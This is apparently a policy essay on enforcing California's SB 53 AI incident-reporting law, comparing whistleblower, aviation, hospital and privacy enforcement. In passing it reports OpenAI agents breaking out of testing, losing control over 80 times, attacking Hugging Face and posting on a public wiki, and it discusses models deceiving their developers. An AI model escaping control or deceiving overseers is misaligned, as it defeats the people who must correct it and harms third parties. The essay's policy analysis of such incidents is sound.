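OpenAI now also wants SB 53 amended to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the Hugging Face attack but might not cover the wiki incident, where the agents posted on a public site and took nothing confidential. A duty to monitor also would not oblige developers to report what they find, so the amendment would need to require both.

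### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Because there are so few AI cases, research on other kinds of hidden wrongdoing is useful. The best-known study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They started from shareholder lawsuits, discarded the weak ones, and were left with 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They then traced who first revealed each one.

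No single group revealed even a fifth of the frauds that someone other than the company itself exposed. Employees revealed 17 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Auditors and the SEC, which have a formal duty to look at the accounts, together revealed about as many as employees did.

On these figures, insiders are an important source but far from the only one. However, many more people look for fraud than for AI incidents. A listed company has investors who lose money when its accounts turn out to be false, as well as auditors and analysts, whereas most AI developers have no independent auditor checking for unreported incidents. One would therefore expect employees to reveal a larger share of AI incidents, at least of those that stay inside the company. The 2026 record doesn't show this yet, but it contains hardly any such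 incidents.

The study, like the table of AI cases, covers only what came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same economists, estimates how much fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. By comparing how much fraud came out at those companies and at others, the paper estimates that only about one fraud in three is detected in normal times. The similarity to the 27 of more than 80 incidents in California's complaint is a coincidence, because the complaint counts events that the company already knew about.

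Protection from retaliation doesn't help when employees see a problem but don't realise they have anything to report. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a review by the inspector general of the US health department, found that staff had entered 14 percent of the harm to Medicare patients it examined in their hospitals' own reporting systems. Staff had not thought of most of the missing events as reportable. OpenAI's on-call team, which saw agents breaking out in June and let the test continue, seems to have made a similar mistake.

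### What awards change

Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where qui tam suits were not available. Health care employees can often bring these suits over fraud because the government pays for much of American health care.

The gap is large, and the economists found no sign that the chance of an award had led to more frivolous suits. But health care is a small part of a sample of 216, and it differs from other industries in other ways besides awards. For example, many clerks and nurses handle false bills, so more employees can notice them, which may explain some of the gap.

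The money may matter because employees risk so much by speaking up. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower claimed to have been fired, pushed out or stripped of responsibilities.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, examined suits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Stronger financial incentives led to more suits. The government also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlement. If money had mainly attracted people with bad cases, those shares should have fallen. This is some reassurance for companies that fear many worthless reports, although longer investigations burden everyone involved.

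Whistleblower awards may prevent wrongdoing as well as reveal it. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the SEC's award programme, which began in 2010. Some companies already faced whistleblower suits under state law because state pension funds held their shares, so the programme changed less for them. Compared with those companies, the others became 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud after the programme began.

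All of this evidence is about fraud, and rewards in large health-care cases can reach tens of millions of dollars. An award under SB 53 could hardly exceed $300,000, so there is no reason to expect the same jump from 14 to 41 percent. Fraud is also illegal by definition, whereas many AI incidents fall below the reporting threshold, so companies can lawfully leave them unreported. The OpenAI employees who had known about the wiki for weeks would have received nothing, however generous the award under SB 53, because without a breach there is no penalty to share.

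## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies report less

A company that reports an incident creates a written account of what its model did and when. If the incident hurt someone, that person's lawyer would want the account. Opponents of private suits therefore argue that allowing them would make companies report less.

A company can report less without lying. It can read "critical safety incident" narrowly, so that doubtful events fall outside it. It can put lawyers in charge of the investigation, because communications with lawyers are often privileged, meaning that the other side in a lawsuit cannot obtain them. It can tell engineers to discuss the matter by phone. Or it can stay silent and hope nobody finds out. SB 53's exemption from public records requests does not remove the worry about lawsuits, because it covers the state's files, and a judge could probably still order the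 company to hand over its own copy of a report.

Supporters of private suits reply that suing a company for failing to report an incident makes hiding it more expensive, which encourages reporting. Their opponents are talking about a different lawsuit, one over the injury itself, and the risk of that suit discourages reporting. The patient in the hospital example can already sue for negligence, so that discouragement exists today, and denying outsiders the right to sue over a missing report would not remove it.

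### When hiding costs less than reporting

Suppose the developer would owe $20 million in damages (L) for the Fresno accident if the patient's lawyers learned that its model was responsible. Let q be the chance that they learn this if the developer stays silent, r the chance if it files a report, and C the extra liability for having hidden the incident.

On average, reporting costs rL and hiding costs q(L + C). Reporting is the cheaper choice when

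C > L(r − q) / q.

If q is 25 percent and a confidential report raises the chance to 30 percent, reporting has an expected cost of $6 million, which is 30 percent of $20 million. Hiding has an expected cost of $5.25 million, which is 25 percent of $21 million, if C is California's maximum penalty of $1 million. The company therefore saves an expected $750,000 by staying silent, and C would have to exceed $4 million for reporting to be less expensive.

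The table shows how large C must be for other values. The second column is for the case where a confidential report adds five percentage points to the chance of a claim. The third is for the case where the state publishes the report, so a claim is certain.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes to light | C needed if reports are confidential | C needed if reports are public |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $10 million | $180 million |
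| 25 percent | $4 million | $60 million |
| 50 percent | $2 million | $20 million |

California's $1 million penalty is too small to deter companies from hiding incidents in any row of the table. The federal FRONTIER Act's maximum of about $100 million after 100 days would be enough in all but one case. Publishing reports would help the Oakland hospital, but it would also give companies much more reason to stay silent unless the penalty rises too. If whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent, the law can deter hiding with a fifth of the penalty when reports are confidential.

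The figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out reputation. It also assumes that the duty to report is clear. If a court would find the event reportable only half the time, C has to be twice as large to have the same effect. For an incident without victims, such as a model deceiving its developer, L is close to zero and even a small penalty makes reporting the better choice. The argument that damages suits discourage reporting is therefore weakest for these incidents, which nobody outside the company can see.

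A large penalty for failing to report gives a company good reason to report the incidents it knows about, but also some reason not to investigate those it only suspects. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from discovery, so an engineer's note can prove both that an incident happened and when the deadline began to run. New York's deadline can start once the company knows the relevant facts, which leaves less room to avoid reporting this way, but a company could still benefit from never gathering those facts.

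### Lawyers in charge of the investigation

Companies that suffer cyberattacks already behave somewhat like this. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, observed that companies increasingly call a lawyer first after a suspected attack, and the lawyer then coordinates everyone else. At the time, they thought it was unclear how much this changed the investigations.

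The researchers then interviewed security teams, lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and brokers, according to Baker (2022) in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. Their later article, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), attributes lawyers' dominant role partly to the belief that lawyers can keep the findings confidential. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) quotes its conclusion that lawyers protect confidentiality by "limiting and shaping the documentation" that staff and consultants produce, often at the expense of the client's long-term security.

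This is the closest match to an AI incident, since the evidence in both cases is mostly logs and messages that the company controls. But interviews can't show how many investigations would have gone better without the lawyers, and the practice comes mainly from fear of being sued over the attack, not for failing to disclose it. No one has proved that an AI developer has done the same.

### What aviation learned from immunity

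The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has tried several times to protect people who report incidents. On 1 January 1968 it began a study of near midair collisions. According to FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), it promised pilots, controllers and others involved that it would take no enforcement action over an incident they reported. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that the policy had ended on 31 December 1971.

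Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that reports fell dramatically once the FAA ended its earlier immunity from punishment. They rose about tenfold when NASA began running a broader reporting system in 1976. These figures come largely from aviation groups that were campaigning to keep immunity, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that fear of punishment suppresses reports. Eisenbraun also says the earlier immunity ended after about a year, but the FAA's own notices show that it lasted four. The FAA said it ended the immunity because later data had confirmed what it learned in the first year, according to a explanation reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

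Immunity can't fully explain why pilots report to NASA's programme. In 1975 the FAA ran a similar programme with immunity, and most aviation organisations opposed it because they did not trust the agency. They supported it once NASA agreed to receive the reports and remove the names. Pilots apparently cared about who read their reports as well as whether they could be punished.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the present terms. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement, except over accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the person broke the rules, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if:

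- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and revealed no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The narrow terms are partly the result of a 1979 dispute. Langhorne Bond, who then ran the FAA, complained that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the programme, answered that about 28 percent of the claimed damage arose because the FAA had not, or could not have, checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. The compromise limited immunity, which had previously covered everyone involved in an incident, to the person who filed the report.

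The number of reports is also a poor measure of how honest or safe an industry is. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, reports that the FAA cited falling near-miss figures as a sign of safety until a consumer group obtained the field reports and found many missing from the database. After changing its procedures, the agency raised its 1984 count from 299 to 589. A jump in AI incident reports after a change in the law could likewise result from better counting.

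The programme transfers badly to frontier AI. Shackelford's *Changes to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities for Mechanics* explains that it protects individual pilots and mechanics. It protects them from the regulator, not from private suits, so if it shows that fear of punishment reduces reporting, an attorney general's penalties can reduce reporting too. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous because there are thousands of pilots, whereas there are so few frontier developers that a description of a model's behaviour would often identify the company even after an official had deleted its name.

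#### Accident reports in court

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and the U.S. Code provides that no part of its report on an accident may be "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". Victims' families can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), General Electric and United Airlines cited the rule when they asked a federal court in Illinois to keep the board's report from the jury.

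Courts disagree about how much of an NTSB report can be used as evidence. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* advises that at most the factual portions are admissible, never the board's opinion on the cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes a case involving Olympic Air in which a court in Washington State struck out the whole report, although the party relying on it argued that it needed only the facts.

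Aircraft manufacturing is more like frontier AI than piloting is, because a few large companies face the same kind of lawsuit repeatedly. But nobody can hide an airliner crash, and the board investigates whether or not the manufacturer volunteers information. The rule may make companies more candid with investigators, though its existence doesn't prove that it does. It also provides little evidence about whether a company would reveal an accident it could have concealed.

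The rule also has the side effect of putting pilots and their families at a disadvantage. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* points out that manufacturers usually take part in the board's investigation, while pilots and their families rarely do and seldom see the evidence until the investigation is over. An AI law that kept reports out of court without giving victims prompt access to the logs would put them at the same disadvantage.

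### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Doctors also worry that disclosing errors will lead to lawsuits. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, most of the Malaysian doctors surveyed said they would disclose an error if the patient was unlikely to sue, though they may act differently in practice.

In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began investigating patient injuries, admitting fault when it found an error, and offering compensation. When it found no error, it explained why and defended against the claim. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010).

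| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The hospitals' total liability costs fell by 59 percent relative to revenue. Staff filed 2,660 internal incident reports in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. But the number had already grown sevenfold between 1998 and 2000, before the programme began, so the programme can't be credited with the whole rise.

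The study compares the same hospitals with their own past and has no control group, so anything else that changed in those years could have produced the result. In 1994 Michigan had capped some malpractice damages and required six months' notice of a suit, and claims fell across the state during the later years of the study. Kachalia and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causality. Still, no flood of expensive lawsuits followed in Michigan, so admitting errors does not necessarily bring one.

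A 2018 study in *Health Affairs* used a better design, comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. Rates of new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and none did worse. Results in Pennsylvania were more mixed. *Breaking the Silence* reports that after a 2002 disclosure law, claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, but disclosed claims settled for much more than undisclosed ones. This may be because hospitals disclosed the worst injuries, which cost the most in any case.

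Like Michigan, a large AI developer can set a single policy and pay claims itself, but the people it harms may not know a model was involved. Someone who wakes up with an unexpected injury after surgery knows which hospital treated her, so an admission adds only a little to the chance that she will claim. Telling the patient in Fresno that a model was involved may lead to a claim that would otherwise never have been made, so the gap between r and q is much wider. Michigan also offered patients money when it disclosed, whereas a developer that files under SB 53 offers the victim nothing.

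### Companies that report their own pollution

Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act are the most direct test, because plaintiffs base them on factories' own discharge reports. But a convincing false report looks the same as an honest report of low pollution, so it is hard to measure whether the suits have made reporting less honest. Factories also have less freedom than AI developers over what they report. Their permits specify what to sample and when, and knowingly filing a false report is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

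Voluntary disclosures are easier to count. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, a 2008 study of that policy, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Companies seem to consider both the risk of staying silent and the consequences of disclosing.

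These were mostly ordinary facilities in industries that inspectors visit. Inspectors do not visit frontier developers, so the threat that prompted many of the disclosures is largely missing.

### Separating the report from the liability

A legislature can try to preserve the incentive to report without shielding careless companies from liability. A good test of any proposal is a case in which the developer had known for a month that its monitoring software was faulty and had put off the repair. The model escapes in Fresno and injures the patient, and the developer files a full and honest report two days later. The developer has complied fully with the reporting law, but its carelessness still caused the injury.

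The table applies the earlier figures to four possible rules.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of hiding | Can the patient recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law today | $6 million | $5.25 million | Yes |
| Privilege for the report | $5 million | $5.25 million | Yes, with other evidence |
| Full immunity after a timely report | Nothing | $5.25 million | No |
| $10 million in liability for silence | $6 million | $7.5 million | Yes |

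A privilege would keep the report out of court but not the facts in it. The patient could still demand the logs and question the engineers who postponed the repair, so the careless developer would still pay damages. Congress chose this design in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which protects reports of cyberattacks and documents that a company creates solely to prepare those reports. Without the word "solely", a company could put its whole investigation into the report and claim that everything was privileged.

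The $5 million in the table assumes that a privileged report adds nothing to the chance of a claim. This assumption is optimistic if the patient hears about the report, because he then knows whom to sue, even though he can't show the report to a jury. State laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence illustrate the problem. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises a study by Ho and Liu, who found that malpractice payments were 13 percent lower in states with such laws. But in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found that the laws did not reduce the risk of a lawsuit, and increased it for doctors who do not perform surgery. Neither result shows whether doctors admitted more errors.

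A safe harbour protects a company that reports on time. If it covered damages, the careless developer could avoid owing the patient anything by filing a form, and would have less reason to repair its monitoring software. A safe harbour that waived only the state's penalties would be much easier to defend. The Attorney General might agree not to fine a developer whose prompt report revealed an inadvertent breach of its own safety framework, while the patient kept his claim for damages. The FAA's version is stricter still and would not help this developer, because it excludes accidents.

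A law could allow private suits only over incidents that a company failed to report. A careless developer that reported an incident would face no new claim, though an injured patient could still sue it for negligence. Because this rule would add liability for hiding incidents but not for reporting them, it best addresses the concern of opponents of private suits that the threat of lawsuits discourages reporting. The legislature would have to state that the new claim is in addition to existing ones. Otherwise, a court could read the law as giving companies full immunity for incidents they report.

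The law would also need a rule for companies that miss the deadline and later reconsider. Suppose the developer realises on day 40 that it should have reported. If a late report still costs the full $10 million, on top of the $6 million it would have risked by reporting on time, coming forward costs $16 million and staying silent costs $7.5 million, so the developer will stay silent. If the law cut the $10 million to $1 million for a company that reports before anyone else exposes the incident, coming forward would cost $7 million and the developer would do better to report.

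Under the FAA's self-disclosure programme, an aircraft manufacturer that fails to file a mandatory defect report cannot get immunity by confessing later, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*. This gives manufacturers more reason to file on time, but little reason to own up once they have missed the deadline. If late reporters got a reduced penalty instead, a company might wait to see whether anyone noticed before reporting. Raising that penalty with each week of delay would limit the waiting, as long as it stayed well below the penalty for being caught.

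## Whether public authorities act, and whether private suits would do better

SB 53 had been in force for just over 11 months by early December 2026. In that time California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI over it, relying mainly on much older laws. No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, and probably none has, because the state can recover one only through a civil action and court files are normally open.

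It is much harder to tell whether the state has quietly looked into other incidents, because officials may decline to discuss an investigation and incident reports are secret. The record below therefore covers only what authorities have done in public, and they may have done a good deal more.

### The public record in 2026

| Date | Authority | Public step | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | California Attorney General | Declined to confirm or deny an investigation into an OpenAI release | SB 53 |
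| 1 June | Florida Attorney General | Sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, nuisance |
| 10 August | Cal OES | Told a state hearing that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable | SB 53 |
| By mid-September | California Attorney General | Announced a formal investigation of the attack | California law generally |
| End of September | California Attorney General | Served a subpoena on OpenAI | California law generally |
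| 16 November | California Attorney General | Sued OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

The February entry concerns the first public accusation under SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring that framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation concerned missing safeguards rather than a missed incident report. The framework called for extra protection against deception and sabotage once a model reached "high" cybersecurity risk, the rating OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex.

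OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had read the same documents, did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, so nobody outside would know if it had examined the claim and found OpenAI's reading reasonable.

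Cal OES has said little more. After the August hearing, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The Office may have received no reports, or several that it kept confidential as the law requires. Its first annual summary, due from January 2027, should show whether it received any.

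Other authorities have also acted mostly under general law. Florida's complaint has ten counts, is more than 80 pages long, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Fifteen states jointly demanded more information about the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released" by OpenAI, although the agents were running in an internal test.

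The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was looking into several AI companies, according to Reuters. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records with little success. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report about the German wiki. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. New York's and Illinois' incident laws have not taken effect yet.

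#### Staff and money

California's Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding to carry out its duties under SB 53, including about $250,000 a year for consultants, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. The department would begin hiring only after the request was approved. The request is more than ten times the minimum that legislative staff had estimated before the law passed, and the state would have to collect five maximum penalties to cover it.

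The California Attorney General's office can also move people from other work. Its complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. That is a good-sized team for one case, but it could not easily handle five. None of this shows whether anyone in the office can read a model's logs.

### The OpenAI suit as a test of public enforcement

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, although people who want private suits fear that an attorney general won't sue an important local employer. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta filed the suit two weeks after the November elections, but he had announced the investigation and the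 subpoena before them.

The state also sued fairly quickly, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that it had played a part in the attack. A private plaintiff might have filed sooner, but with less evidence. An attorney general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue, while a private plaintiff has to file a case first. OpenAI admitted in response to California's questions that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No private suit is known to have uncovered anything comparable.

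The subpoena had limits too, since the state says it still lacks details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. Now that there is a lawsuit, a judge can decide what OpenAI must hand over.

Those documents could also resolve contradictions in the public accounts. The complaint says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report says that one of its own alerts led staff to investigate. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research could not settle what went wrong inside the company because they had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it had responded; the state made no such agreement.

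SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty when a company fails to file a required report or follow its safety framework. The older laws he chose let him ask a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up profits from practices he considers unsafe, and they don't require him to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident. Although the caption doesn't cite SB 53, the state could still argue under the unfair competition law that OpenAI violated it.

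The attack was already public when the Attorney General's office began investigating, so none of this shows that the office would find a hidden incident. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) asked anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward. The office evidently expects some of its evidence to come from insiders and victims.

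Voters can also replace an active enforcer with a passive one, or the reverse. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, according to Lau and colleagues. A company that now faces little pressure in one of those states could face much more next year.

### What a $1 million penalty deters

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals roughly 18 hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

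Suppose that reporting an incident would force the developer to postpone a launch, and that hiding it saves $20 million. Even if the state were certain to find out and impose the maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer would still be $19 million better off. Unlike the earlier Fresno calculation, which concerned damages owed to an injured patient, this one applies even if nobody was hurt.

For a fine alone to deter the developer, it must be at least the gain from hiding divided by the chance of being caught. With a gain of $20 million, that means:

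| Chance of being caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | $20 million |
| 50 percent | $40 million |
| 10 percent | $200 million |

However, a company could face more than one fine, because hiding a single incident could break several duties. A company that missed the report, ignored its own framework and misled the public about catastrophic risk might owe $3 million. Fines for separate incidents would also add up. If all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control had been reportable and unreported, the maximum would have been $80 million in California and $238 million in New York, where the limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. But no court has found that any of the 80 was reportable, and most probably were not.

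An order to give up profits is a stronger deterrent than the fine, but its effect depends heavily on detection. If the developer loses its whole $20 million gain when caught and also pays $1 million, hiding still makes financial sense unless the chance of being caught is above about 95 percent. At 50 percent, the developer gains $9.5 million on average by hiding. An order that stops a company from selling or training a model could cost far more, since one lost day of sales would exceed SB 53's maximum penalty.

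California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the courts may count every misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A missed report to Cal OES would probably count as one violation, while a false assurance about safety that reached a million customers might count as many more. OpenAI may therefore face larger penalties for its public statements than for failing to report to the state.

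The effects of reputational harm and injury claims are harder to estimate. A company that expects an incident to become public can limit the harm to its reputation by announcing it first. If someone is seriously hurt, the damages may be far larger than any fine, so ordinary injury law probably provides most of the deterrence in those cases. Neither pressure is reliable when a model deceives its developer and nobody outside notices.

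Letting outsiders sue for the same $1 million could raise the chance that a known violation leads to a penalty, but it would not make the penalty large enough.

### Fingerprints in Illinois, faces in Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known American example of private enforcement of a technology law. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally.

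Facebook users in Illinois sued in 2015 over a feature that recognised faces in photographs. Facebook settled for $650 million, and about 1.6 million people received nearly $400 each. In November 2021 the company shut down the feature worldwide and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited wider public concern and uncertain regulation, so the shutdown can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

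Texas had a similar consent rule, which only its attorney general could enforce. The rule had been in force since at least 2009, but Texas did not bring its first case under it until February 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. By then the feature was gone. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, or roughly $45 per Texan, compared with about $50 per Illinois resident in the private settlement.

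The comparison is quite favourable to both private and public enforcement. Private plaintiffs sued seven years before the Texas Attorney General did, while the company was still using the feature. The Attorney General eventually won a similar sum per resident, which went to the state. A public enforcer that looks idle may just be slow, and 11 months of SB 53 is a very short record to judge by.

Private suits in Illinois also targeted conduct that did much less harm. White Castle, a restaurant chain, had its workers scan their fingers to see their pay stubs and use its computers. Latrina Cothron, a manager, sued over the lack of proper consent. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe about 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, although nobody accused it of letting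 their fingerprints be stolen. The court noted that judges could award less and invited the legislature to revisit the law.

In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. Under that limit, 9,500 workers could recover between $9.5 million and $47.5 million in total. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million.

Business groups say the law allows ruinous claims over harmless time clocks. Privacy advocates answer that a stolen fingerprint, unlike a password, can't be replaced, so the law has to protect people before the theft. I think the better lesson for AI incidents is about counting.

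A law that lets outsiders sue over an unreported incident should state that each missed report is one violation, no matter how many customers used the model or how many days passed, unless the legislature deliberately chooses a capped daily penalty.

The many Illinois suits over finger scans are a poor guide to how many a law allowing suits over unreported AI incidents would produce. Workers know when they have scanned a finger, but a hospital may never learn that an AI model caused its equipment to fail.

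### Pay slips and the state's unread notices

California's PAGA lets employees sue for Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf. The UCLA Labor Center's *California's Hero Labor Law* (2020) put the state's 2019 receipts from the law at over $88 million. Supporters of PAGA point out that most claims concern unpaid wages, and that workers who have signed away their right to join a class action can often still use the law.

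Employers complain about being penalized for technicalities. An employee who gets the right pay but an incomplete pay slip has suffered little, yet the same omission across a large workforce can produce an enormous penalty. In one case, a federal judge ordered Walmart to pay about $102 million, nearly all of it over information missing from pay slips. An appeals court overturned the award in 2021.

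An employee must notify the state's labour agency before suing, which is supposed to let officials take over important cases and discourage bad ones. California's Legislative Analyst reported in 2016 that the agency estimated it had reviewed or investigated fewer than 1 percent of these notices. If SB 53 copied the 60-day notice from environmental law and nobody had time to read the notices, the waiting period would only delay suits.

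The 2024 reform kept private enforcement but changed the penalties and narrowed the violations an employee can sue over. An employer that had already taken all reasonable steps to comply now owes at most 15 percent of the usual penalty, and one that takes those steps within 60 days of the notice owes at most 30 percent. Workers' share of the penalties rose from 25 to 35 percent. An employee can now generally sue only over violations she suffered herself. Previously, an employee who had suffered one violation could also sue over others that affected only her colleagues.

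A version for AI could reduce the penalty for a developer that had a working system for spotting incidents but missed one by mistake. It would need an exception for deliberate concealment, since a company that hid an incident could otherwise wait for the notice and then claim the reduced penalty.

### Fraud suits with and without the government

Whistleblowers' suits under the False Claims Act are the most lucrative form of private enforcement in the United States. The Justice Department reported a record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act for the fiscal year ending in September 2025. More than $5.3 billion of that came from cases whistleblowers had started, and they filed 1,297 new cases that year.

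The department joins only about a quarter of the cases, but those have produced roughly nine-tenths of the money recovered over the years. Officials may pick the stronger cases, or cases may become stronger once government investigators work on them. Both explanations are probably true, and both suggest that private enforcement works best when a capable public enforcer is also involved.

Officials sometimes decline strong cases. Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, accused it of paying doctors to prescribe its multiple sclerosis drugs. The government declined to take over the case, and he pursued it for ten years. Biogen settled for $900 million in 2022 without admitting wrongdoing, and he received about $250 million. Largely because of that settlement, cases the government had declined brought in more money that year than those it had joined.

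These suits are based on money the government lost, which only sometimes reflects harm to people. Kickbacks may lead doctors to choose the wrong drug, but billing fraud can cost the government a lot without hurting any patient. A model that deceives its developer costs the government nothing, so a similar suit would need a fixed penalty in place of the loss. A 30 percent share of a penalty capped at $1 million is at most $300,000, too little for a lawyer to spend ten years on the case.

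### Injury suits against AI companies

Families sued AI companies over chatbots well before most states did. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character Technologies chatbot. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims and let her treat the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

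In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that the teenager had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

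By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users, according to the Associated Press. The Florida Attorney General's Office uses some of the same legal theories as the families, including failure to protect minors from a product the office considers dangerous. The families may have shown the states that such cases were possible, although several states had begun examining chatbots on their own.

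These suits clearly concern serious harm, but they are weaker evidence that discovery reveals what regulators miss. The Raines found the conversations on their son's phone before they sued, and Garcia's case settled before a trial could make the companies' internal records public. Discovery can also be hard on plaintiffs. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who had attended their son's memorial.

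Litigation over social media is a better example. Filings unsealed in November 2025 described an internal Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts and families suing Meta alleged that it had suppressed the findings, while Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed. The plaintiffs had obtained the records through discovery, years after Meta did the research.

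#### Could Hugging Face sue?

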